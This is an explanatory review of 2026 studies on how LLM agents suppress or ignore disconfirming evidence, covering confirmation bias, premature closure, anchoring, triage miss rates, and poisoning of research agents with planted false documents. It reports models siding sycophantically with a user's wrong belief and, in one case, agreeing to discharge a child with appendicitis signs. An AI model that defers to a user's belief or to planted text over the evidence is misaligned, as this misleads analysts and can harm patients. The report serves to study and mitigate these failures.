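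Some models stop searching too early more often than others. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 classify the errors in step-by-step records of agents' searches. On one set of 100 search tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped before gathering enough evidence in 75, while MiroThinker-30B did so in only one. They also examined 100 research tasks for each of two report-writing systems. One system overlooked contradictions or relied too heavily on one source in 10 tasks, and the other did so in 23.

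### One false answer against many records

*DRNoise* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps looking for contrary evidence after it finds an easy answer. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document states the answer, so the agent has to combine supplier lists, certificate dates and delivery records. Two separate sets of these records both lead to Brindle Components. The researchers then add a single short trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead, and leave the question and the truthful records unchanged.

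The review gives the agent the hypothesis that Orison is the answer. The records are the disconfirming evidence, because they would be improbable if Orison were the supplier that met both conditions. The test is demanding because the agent must assemble that evidence from several documents, while it can read the false answer in one sentence.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
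|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The last column is the share of tasks that a model solved without the false document but answered with the planted falsehood when it was included. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13% of the tasks without the false document, so its smaller fall is weak evidence of resistance.

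Much of the loss with GPT-5.4 occurs because the agent often stops searching before it has collected all the evidence. With the false document present, it still retrieved at least one truthful record in all 100 tasks, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. When the researchers gave the model all the records and the false document at once, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, which suggests that it can usually weigh the evidence once it has it. However, in two of the three failed runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving text that refuted it.

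In the baseline run, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 tasks correctly with the false document present. A general instruction to verify evidence raised that to 28. Two instructions that were more specific, distinguishing summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. An analyst could use the same wording, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of trap the agent faced.

GPT-5.4 also did much better, with 63 correct answers, when the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer outright. The agent seems to give more weight to plain statements than to conclusions it has to piece together, whichever side they support. That tendency would still suppress contrary evidence in many real files, where the favoured explanation is clearly summarised and the evidence against it is scattered through logs and invoices.

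### False documents added to web research

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran a similar test on longer research reports. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, generated documents supporting it and added them to the agents' ordinary web search results. They tested two open agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. No report endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did when one was added. Adding more made little difference, with the rate peaking at 61.0% with three.

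The timing of the false documents mattered far more. Their conclusion was adopted in 40.5% of reports when they entered before the research began, and in 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. Later research evidently gives an agent some chance to correct an early error. An analyst who adds a last-minute document to an assistant's file should therefore ask for another round of searching before the assistant starts writing.

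The false documents' position in the search results barely affected adoption, which was 66.2% near the top and 64.5% near the bottom. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding. Ranking has a strong effect when it determines which documents an agent opens, but may matter less when the agent reads a whole list of ten results.

The models could recognize the false documents when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, had all classified as misleading. Asking DeerFlow to verify evidence during its research reduced adoption of the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, the rates were 20–58%. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document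 and 54% with three.

These rates measure credulity more directly than suppression. The researchers did not count how many contrary documents each agent found and left out. Some of the false conclusions concern fictitious studies or events, so a search may turn up no document that contradicts them.

### Rare items and false alarms

Researchers usually describe an assistant's triage performance with two rates. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of relevant items that the assistant keeps. *Specificity* is the share of irrelevant items that it sets aside.

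Suppose that 10,000 items arrive, 20 of them matter, and the assistant has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Kept | Set aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that matter | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other items | 998 | 8,982 | 9,980 |
| Total | 1,017 | 8,983 | 10,000 |

The assistant finds 19 of the 20 items that matter and raises 998 false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of the items it keeps that matter, is therefore below 2% (19 of 1,017). Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that set everything aside would be right about 99.8% of the items, while the assistant is right about 90%.

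The missed item is also hard to find afterwards. An analyst who checks 100 of the 8,983 discarded items at random has about a 1.1% chance of finding it.

### Screening papers for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, so reviewers often screen thousands of titles and abstracts. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* gives AI-assisted screening a sensitivity of 87.8% to 95.8% and a specificity of 44.2% to 80.9%. The balance between the two varies by model. In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 94% and 80%. Most of these studies tested models from 2024, so current ones may do better.

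*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* shows on a large scale how precision falls when relevant studies are rare. On a balanced test set of 800 records, the best precision was 0.927. The researchers then ran the best combinations of model and prompt on 119,695 records from the searches for 23 reviews. Sensitivity ranged from 0.756 to 1.000, but precision was only 0.004 to 0.096. At the lowest precision, a reviewer would have to read about 250 of the abstracts the models kept to find one relevant study.

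Reviewers can instruct a model to keep anything doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o kept all 13 studies that people selected in the end, but it also kept 96 unnecessarily. That trade-off is worthwhile when missing one trial would be a serious problem.

Checking a small sample of excluded papers can miss a large number of wrong exclusions. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,413 of 43,142 articles on public policy. Two people reviewed 100 of these and found no errors, which gave an estimated error rate of 0% with an upper limit of 4%. But 4% of 41,413 is about 1,660 articles, nearly as many as the 1,729 that GPT-4 kept, so the check can't rule out that GPT-4 discarded about half the relevant literature.

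Two models offer only partial protection. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review, used two models and sent low-confidence cases to people. It acknowledges that both models could confidently reject the same relevant study, and nothing would then prompt a person to look at it.

People miss relevant papers too. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), two human reviewers overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and two models correctly included it. Screening studies usually treat the human decisions as correct, so they can count a model's correct inclusion as a false positive.

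### Sorting security alerts and threat reports

Security teams face a similar problem. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that a security operations centre may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. Estimates of the share that are false range from 40–45% in industry surveys to nearly 99% in some academic studies.

Models can do very well when they have the relevant data. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents 135 alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic that triggered it. GPT-5 recognized 52 of the 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognized 54 attacks and 73 false alarms. But 41% of these alerts were real attacks, a much higher share than many teams see. A perfect score on 80 false alarms is also compatible with a true error rate of almost 4%, which could mean hundreds of false alarms flagged as attacks each day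 in a large centre.

Results were much worse when the agent had to find the evidence itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack through a live security system, where agents had to retrieve the data to judge each alert. Every existing approach they studied missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. The two studies used different data, so the need to search may not explain the whole gap.

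Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that challenges each proposed decision before closing an alert. A separate component, the judge, compares the decision and the challenge with the evidence, then either settles the alert or sends it back for another round of investigation. This system missed only 3.1% of attack-related alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. The result suggests many of the earlier misses came from ending the investigation too soon.

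Threat researchers also triage written reports. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 488 articles that analysts at a large technology company had accepted or rejected for further investigation. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two specially trained versions of OpenAI models. They kept 91% to 100% of the articles that the analysts had accepted, but the analysts had accepted only 27% to 40% of the articles that the models kept. The priorities that the models assigned to accepted articles matched the analysts' priorities 55% to 60% of the time. A busy team may never reach an accepted article that is wrongly given a low priority.

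### Whether the missed items are the anomalous ones

An average miss rate counts all relevant items equally. In the example of 10,000 items, suppose that 18 of the 20 relevant ones fit what the analyst already expects and 2 contradict it. An assistant that misses only one of the 20 has a sensitivity of 95%, even if the missed item is half of the contrary evidence. Even a 99% sensitivity measured over thousands of items could hide the loss of every anomaly, if anomalies were rare enough.

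Unusual items may well be at greater risk of being screened out, because people write screening criteria around what they expect to find, and an anomaly may not fit them.

One small comparison suggests that AI screening doesn't miss only borderline abstracts. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an AI platform missed 12 of 119 relevant abstracts. Human reviewers had initially disagreed about 2 of those 12 (17%), compared with 22 of all 160 abstracts (14%). Twelve misses are too few for a firm conclusion, and a paper can be clearly relevant and still contradict the prevailing view.

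No published study appears to have tested whether language models doing triage discard contrary items more often than comparable supporting ones. Studies of alert triage come closest, because an analyst who assumes that most alerts are false loses disconfirming evidence whenever a model misses an attack. But the miss rates don't show whether the models overlook unfamiliar attacks more often than familiar ones. Researchers already have much of the data needed to test this in systematic reviews. The medical collection that Xiao and colleagues used records the direction of each study's result, so a researcher could run a screening model on it and compare the exclusion rates for favourable and unfavourable findings.

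## Experiments on evidence against a favoured answer

Most tests of summarizing and searching give a model a question but no answer to defend. Analysts rarely start without a favoured answer. The investigator of the warehouse fire may already suspect the wiring when she opens the file, and may well tell the assistant so. In experiments closer to her situation, a model forms a hypothesis or receives one from a user, then encounters evidence against it or has a chance to look for some.

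### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. An experimenter told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the example suggests a narrower one, such as even numbers that go up by two. Someone who guesses that rule and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 gets a yes both times and doesn't discover the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal it, because the experimenter would say yes to a triple that the guess rules out.

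In Wason's experiment, only six people announced the right rule on their first attempt, although 21 found it eventually. Wason divided the number of tests that did not fit a person's current guess by the number that did. This ratio averaged 1.79 among people who were right the first time and 0.24 among the rest.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the task. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, including the hidden one. The model then alternates between stating a guess and proposing a test, for up to 45 rounds, while a program checks whether each test fits the current guess. The study's count of eleven models includes three twice, once with written reasoning before the answer and once without.

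All eleven models proposed more tests that fitted their guess than tests that did not. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find more rules. The share of games in which a model found the rule ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model must pick one property of the last triple and build a new triple that is opposite in that respect. In *Dual-Goal*, the model must find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, and two neutral labels replace "yes" and "no". The paper reports that such instructions raised rule discovery from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the average for the six set-ups with reasoning, not for all eleven.

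| Average share of rules found | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Across all eleven, the figure rises from 32% to 39%. An analyst who uses a fast model with reasoning switched off can therefore expect less benefit from this kind of advice, and Dual-Goal might do harm.

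A low ratio isn't always a sign of bias. Psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Someone who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing by two" will learn that the guess is wrong by trying 1, 5, 9. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because the hidden rules in their experiments are generally broad. Better performance also doesn't require a higher ratio. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

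The researchers also used *distillation* to train Qwen3 models to seek refuting tests without the instruction. They collected the responses that a model wrote under Think-in-Opposites, then trained a model to produce them from the ordinary prompt. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the 32-billion-parameter model's responses almost tripled the smaller model's success rate. Models trained on their own Think-in-Opposites responses also got better at a different game, working out which objects switch on a machine, but the instruction itself helped them more.

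The training helped the smaller model with competition mathematics too. When the researchers told it that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more tries, it eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, up from 33% before the training. The larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance. An analyst's file seldom contains a message as plain as "your answer is wrong", so this result is weak evidence of how the trained models would handle a single contrary report.

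### Confidence and stopping early

A model that reports high confidence in a wrong answer has little reason to test it. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, measured confidence with Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a hidden rule, such as "colours must alternate", from which cards the game accepts. On each turn the model plays a card, states the rule it thinks most likely and its confidence in that rule, and decides whether to risk a formal guess. All twelve models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, the rule was often right only about 20% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the game's format, since a model can give wrong answers for up to 30 turns when the rule is hard, but the round soon ends when the rule is easy.

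The models differed considerably in how soon they announced a rule. GPT-5.2 solved 95% of its rounds and made only 0.28 wrong guesses per round, but it had the right rule for an average of 3.5 turns before announcing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed early and were often wrong. Louapre did not analyse whether the models chose cards that could refute their rule, and there was no human comparison group. Eleusis therefore measures overconfidence and timing, but not confirmation bias.

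In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied when models commit to a diagnosis. They split each of 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings. The model saw one finding at a time, along with ten possible diagnoses, and had to either wait or give a final diagnosis. Three other models marked the point where the findings left only one possible diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

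Seven of the nine models in the study ran both with and without extended reasoning. They answered before the marked point in 25% to 99% of cases without it and in 94% to almost 100% with it. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered also fell from 73% to 37%. Reasoning had helped in Wason's task, where a model can keep playing after a wrong guess without penalty. In this study, the first diagnosis ends the case, so a model that reasons its way to a plausible answer too soon cannot correct it.

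The researchers then prevented the models from answering until they had seen the findings up to the marked point. Of the cases where a model had originally answered early, 33% to 51%, depending on the model, went from failure to success. Far fewer went from success to failure, so the net gain was 30 to 48 percentage points. In many of these cases, the model would have found the right diagnosis if it had read on.

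However, a doctor has no marker showing when the evidence is sufficient, and a model can also wait too long. In a later comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11% of cases but never answered in 60%. Feng and colleagues reduced both errors with a checking procedure. One call to the model proposes a diagnosis, and a separate call reviews whether the findings so far favour it over other diagnoses. The second call must quote those findings, and a program checks the quotations against the record. The model also receives reference notes on which findings distinguish similar diseases. The procedure raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 34% to 85%.

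In tests on 200 cases, removing the reference notes lowered scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered them by 3.5 to 9.0. Information about which findings are diagnostic seems to have helped more than a second look at the case.

Premature closure can also mean choosing an answer when none fits. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 495 medical exam questions and allowed the models to decline. Five models still picked an option 53% to 82% of the time. Prompting the models to abstain when uncertain lowered the average from about 70% to 48%, although Grok 3, which improved most, also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly. These figures measure failure to abstain and don't show that the models ignored contrary evidence, because a model may pick the least bad option without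 overlooking any finding against it.

In more open conversations, the five models gave premature advice in 73% to 96% of cases that lacked important details but sounded harmless, compared with only 5% to 36% of cases that lacked such details but sounded urgent. In one example that does involve contrary evidence, a user describes a five-year-old with fever and classic signs of appendicitis, then asks for notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

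Models that have to request each test result also request less of the available information late in a case. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, and they often did not request genetic results that guide treatment.

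Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right at the end. However, the last round required a more exact diagnosis, and 51% of the fully correct first diagnoses also lost marks by then, so the 66% may partly reflect the stricter standard rather than models clinging to a first impression. In one case, models correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone-marrow disorder to acute leukaemia but did not give its full classification. A language model scored the diagnoses, and the researchers checked its scoring against one experienced haematologist. Only 8.8% of 1,008 assessments of the models' written reasoning recorded an error such as anchoring or premature closure, so someone who reads the reasoning may not notice when a model stopped considering alternatives too soon.

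### Answers that stay the same

Stopping early can keep a model from seeing contrary evidence, but other experiments show it that evidence directly. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, used logic puzzles with invented words so that a model can't rely on facts it already knows. A puzzle in this style might state that Atools normally glow and that Deraw is an Atool, which supports the conclusion that Deraw glows. The next message adds that blue Atools don't glow and that Deraw is blue. The right answer after each message follows from the puzzle's logic.

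On puzzles about general rules and their exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after 97% of the updates that supported a conclusion it had accepted, but after only 3.5% of the updates that defeated it. Some models kept the conclusion even when they labelled the contrary evidence correctly. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the contrary updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer after 20% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%.

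Reasoning cut the gap between Qwen3-32B's accuracy on supporting and contrary updates from 67 points to less than 1. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its gap on the same puzzles was 67 points. On simpler puzzles about inherited properties, GPT-5-mini had almost no gap.

The gap could arise without a preference for agreeable evidence, because a model that merely repeated its last answer would also do well on supporting updates and badly on contrary ones. Sadhu and colleagues measure a failure to revise, whatever its cause. Recognition of contrary evidence was also sensitive to question order. When they asked about the effect of an update before asking for the conclusion, the share of contrary updates that Gemma-4-31B labelled correctly fell from 97% to 26%.

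When agents analyse real data, their background knowledge can compete with the evidence in the file. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They also altered copies of each dataset so that some lacked the evidence for the correct answer and others supported a different option. They confirmed every change by recalculating a statistic they had chosen in advance.

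In one question, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list and then answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left".

Zhang and Li call this *noticing without acting*. The agent's observations reflect the change in the data, but its answer does not. Unlike in evidence non-uptake, the agent may discuss the missing data in its reasoning and still give the old answer. In 35% of runs where the evidence was missing, the Claude agents stated that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

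The question format encouraged this because the agents had to choose from a list. They could remember the answer from training or find it by ruling out the other options. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the credit agents earned for the original answer fell by more than half. Their accuracy on intact data did not change.

Reversed data are a stricter test because they support a particular rival answer. The Claude agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes had probably outweighed it.

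The problem does not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, but only 41% of their runs gave the right answer and responded properly to both kinds of change. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 18 questions, but agents built on OpenAI's models showed the same pattern.

### A belief stated by the user

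*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with what the user appears to believe, could easily lead it to suppress disconfirming evidence, because analysts often reveal the conclusion they favour when they ask for help. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a small collection of documents to search and asked them questions about fictional people and events. In some runs, the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

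The table shows how many percentage points three rates fell when the user suggested the wrong answer. A contrary document is one that supports the right answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs where the search found a contrary document | Runs where the model opened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
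| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy, so the effect is not inevitable. Missing responses made the tenth model's results unusable.

The models that lost accuracy did so at different stages. The two GPT-5.6 models' searches often stopped returning contrary documents. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and the search tool matched keywords, so a tool that searches by meaning might reduce the loss. Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary documents but opened them less often. GLM-5 and Haiku opened them about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers.

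An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis had equally varied effects. The share of runs in which Qwen3-Next opened contrary documents rose by 22.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened contrary documents hardly more often. MiniMax opened them in a share of runs that was 7 points higher, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Counting the contrary documents an assistant opened is therefore a poor way to check its conclusion.

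These results fit sycophancy, but also confirmation bias or ordinary trust in the user. When models stated their own first guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, which points towards the user's influence. The comparison is imperfect because the models' guesses differed from the user's and were not always wrong.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated patients who had settled on a wrong diagnosis. It turned 1,273 exam questions into three-round conversations in which a model playing the patient stressed the details that fitted the wrong diagnosis and played down the others without omitting them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and ChatGPT-3.5's fell from 64% to 25%, the level of random guessing. The stronger models lost the least accuracy, and all six models tested are now old.

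The researchers also found that more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief, which they take as a sign of conformity, but the fall in accuracy is better evidence. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match the belief a third of the time. The belief was also the wrong option that the researchers' scoring model had rated most plausible, so it may have been a common error anyway.

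Warning the models about patient bias helped little. Passing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, recovered much of the lost accuracy for most of them. Many of the conversations must therefore still have contained enough information to reach the right diagnosis, although o1-mini may also have been better at diagnosis.

A question can imply a belief without stating it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) compared pairs of questions, such as what evidence supports the view that small doses of the food additive MSG are harmful, and what evidence challenges it. Such rewording substantially changed the models' factual accuracy. However, a person who asks for supporting evidence may want exactly that, and a model that supplies it is following instructions. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) separates obedience from sycophancy by comparing prompts that ask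 for support with prompts that only mention the user's opinion.

### Anchoring by earlier work

Notes from an earlier stage can influence a model much as a user's belief does. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play several medical specialists who shared the record of a fictional child with sudden obsessive symptoms after an infection. Early notes strongly influenced the later specialists, even when newer evidence contradicted the notes. Hiding the notes reduced this effect. The simulated neurologist repeatedly and wrongly cited one real study as refuting a link between the symptoms and infection.

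The simulated specialists changed their views most reliably when a moderator or a prompt pointed out a contradiction and required them to address it. Since doctors disagree about such cases, the simulation can show what changes a model's opinion but not whether the new opinion is right.

Xiao and Yu tested for similar effects in a controlled experiment, filling a model's history with ten steps of research along a dead end and then asking it to continue. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 24% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long neutral history and 100% with no history. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 4 to 17 percentage points, relative to the neutral history. Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so handing a stalled investigation to a new assistant may help little if it also receives the old notes.

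The first search result can anchor a model's answer. Listing a document supporting the wrong answer above one supporting the right answer made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. In Feng and colleagues' medical cases, where findings arrive one by one, rearranging the early findings changed the outcome 29% to 53% of the time.

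### When keeping the answer is reasonable

A model that keeps a well-supported answer despite one contrary result may be reasoning well. Under Bayes' rule, if earlier evidence favours an answer by 1,000 to 1 and a new item counts against it by 20 to 1, the odds are still 50 to 1 in its favour. Similarly, a biologist who found that PECAM1 was inactive in endothelial cells would probably suspect a mislabelled file before doubting that the gene is normally active there.

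This defence accounts for part of what Zhang and Li found. Their agents followed reversed data far more often when the genes had no recognizable names, as a reasoner with strong background knowledge should. The defence is weaker for reversals that would not surprise a biologist, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, and the agents followed only 67% of those.

Most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict with known biology. An analyst who asks what a dataset shows needs to know if it contradicts the assistant's answer, even if the assistant has good reasons to distrust the data. The agents did give one useful signal, because each had to state whether the data supported its answer. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the data.

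Background knowledge can't explain the results with invented words, because the puzzles supplied all the relevant facts. GPT-5.1 still almost never revised its answer. In the searches with a mistaken user, the user was unsure and had asked for a check, so their opinion was no reason to run searches that missed the evidence against it. A model could reasonably have given that opinion some weight if the documents disagreed.

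Models also give too much weight to misleading evidence. Feng and colleagues added a misleading finding to 318 cases, in a weak version and a strong one. With the strong version, final accuracy was up to 26.7 points lower than with the weak one, and the models still assigned more probability to the wrong diagnosis after seeing all the genuine findings. Misleading findings had some effect even when the models already had sufficient evidence.

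## Records of agents and deployed assistants at work

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the contrary evidence and when the model would see it. Researchers can study how an agent treats evidence it finds during a longer task by reading its *trace*, the step-by-step record of what it wrote, which tools it used and what results it received. Ríos-García and colleagues read the traces of agents that carry out scientific work. Like an analyst, such an agent has to gather results and decide what the results support.

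### Turning a trace into a graph

The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in total on tasks from eight areas of science. Four areas mostly require following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to make a molecule from ingredients that can be bought, requires strategy. The other three require forming and testing hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify metal ions in a solution or infer the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

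Each model ran inside two *scaffolds*, programs that pass the model's requests to its tools and return the results. For this analysis, the researchers sampled only traces from the ReAct scaffold, because it has the model write out its reasoning between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps.

| Label | What the agent does at that step |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Proposes an explanation |
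| Test | Sets out to check a prediction |
| Evidence | Obtains a result |
| Judgment | Justifies a conclusion |
| Update | Changes a belief |
| Commitment | Settles on a hypothesis |

In a second pass, the same model drew arrows between related steps and labeled each with the type of link, such as "using" or "contradicting". This turned the trace into a graph that the researchers could search for fixed patterns.

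In an invented example, an agent proposes that a solution contains silver (hypothesis) and adds chloride to see whether a white solid forms (test). One does (evidence), but lead would also produce a white solid, so the result barely distinguishes the two metals. The agent then adds ammonia, and the solid remains (evidence). Silver chloride would have dissolved, unlike lead chloride, so this result counts strongly against silver. If the agent still concludes that the metal is silver, and no arrow connects the ammonia result to any later step, the graph shows evidence non-uptake. If the graph instead records the ammonia result as contradicting the silver hypothesis and leading to an update, it shows *refutation-driven revision*.

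### How often agents ignored results

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| Evidence non-uptake | 68% |
| A hypothesis that the agent never tests | 53% |
| Refutation-driven revision | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Non-uptake was most common in the procedural tasks (82% of traces), followed by synthesis planning (66%) and the hypothesis-driven tasks (60%). Untested hypotheses were more common in the hypothesis-driven tasks (63%) than in the sample as a whole.

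These figures are easy to misread because they count traces rather than results. If an agent receives 20 results in each run and has a 5% chance of ignoring any one of them, about 64% of its traces will contain at least one ignored result, even though it uses 95% of the results. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to ignore something, which might explain part of the high rate in procedural work. Some of the ignored results there may also have been trivial.

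The 26% also doesn't measure how often agents responded to contrary evidence, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and many procedural tasks give it little to refute. The figures are mildly encouraging. If 71% of traces contain no update, at most 29% contain one, so refutation was involved in about nine out of ten traces where the agent changed its mind.

It would be more useful to know how often agents revised their views after a result contradicted them. The researchers could calculate this because the graphs already mark contradictions. They could also compare the share of contradicting results that agents ignored with the share of supporting results they ignored, which the published 68% combines. That comparison would come close to a differential omission rate for agents at work.

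### A model as the labeller

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the three models under study. To limit errors, the researchers required it to support every label and link with a quotation, and software checked that the quotation appeared in the cited message. This check can catch invented links but can't detect links the labeller missed. Non-uptake is a pattern of missing links, so any link the labeller missed made a result look ignored. A result could also look ignored if the agent used it without saying so.

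The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones on 25 traces. Human annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because an expert had already revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading of the traces. High agreement is also easy to reach when a label is rare. If only 5% of steps are updates, someone who never uses that label will still agree with a perfect annotator on 95% of steps. The paper also gives an adjusted agreement score of 0.853 between the human annotators, but for yes-or-no labels that score is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it doesn't correct for rare labels.

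Two experts also annotated 773 traces without the model. They used different categories, such as planning, attempts at validation and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). Their work supports the finding that agents are better at retrieving information than at validating results, but it does not check the 68% figure.

Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that better scaffolds alone cannot repair these failures seems too strong. In their statistical model of task success, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. But both of their scaffolds were basic, and neither had a separate component to challenge the agent's conclusions. Tsegai and colleagues' system for security alerts and Feng and colleagues' procedure for diagnosis both had such a component, and both improved results considerably.

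The researchers also had agents continue from part of an earlier successful run. In procedural work, the first one or two steps were enough to improve results. In synthesis planning and two of the hypothesis-driven areas, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two. Starting an agent on a promising line of inquiry may therefore not be enough to get a sound conclusion. The three models are now old, though, with the GPT-4o version dating from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

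### Reports that contradict their own records

Newer agents have attempted longer projects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, collected 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists who work or have worked at US Department of Energy laboratories. They gave each of nine agents the original paper, its code and data, and a list of conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. They set no time limit and relaunched each agent up to five times to review its own work.

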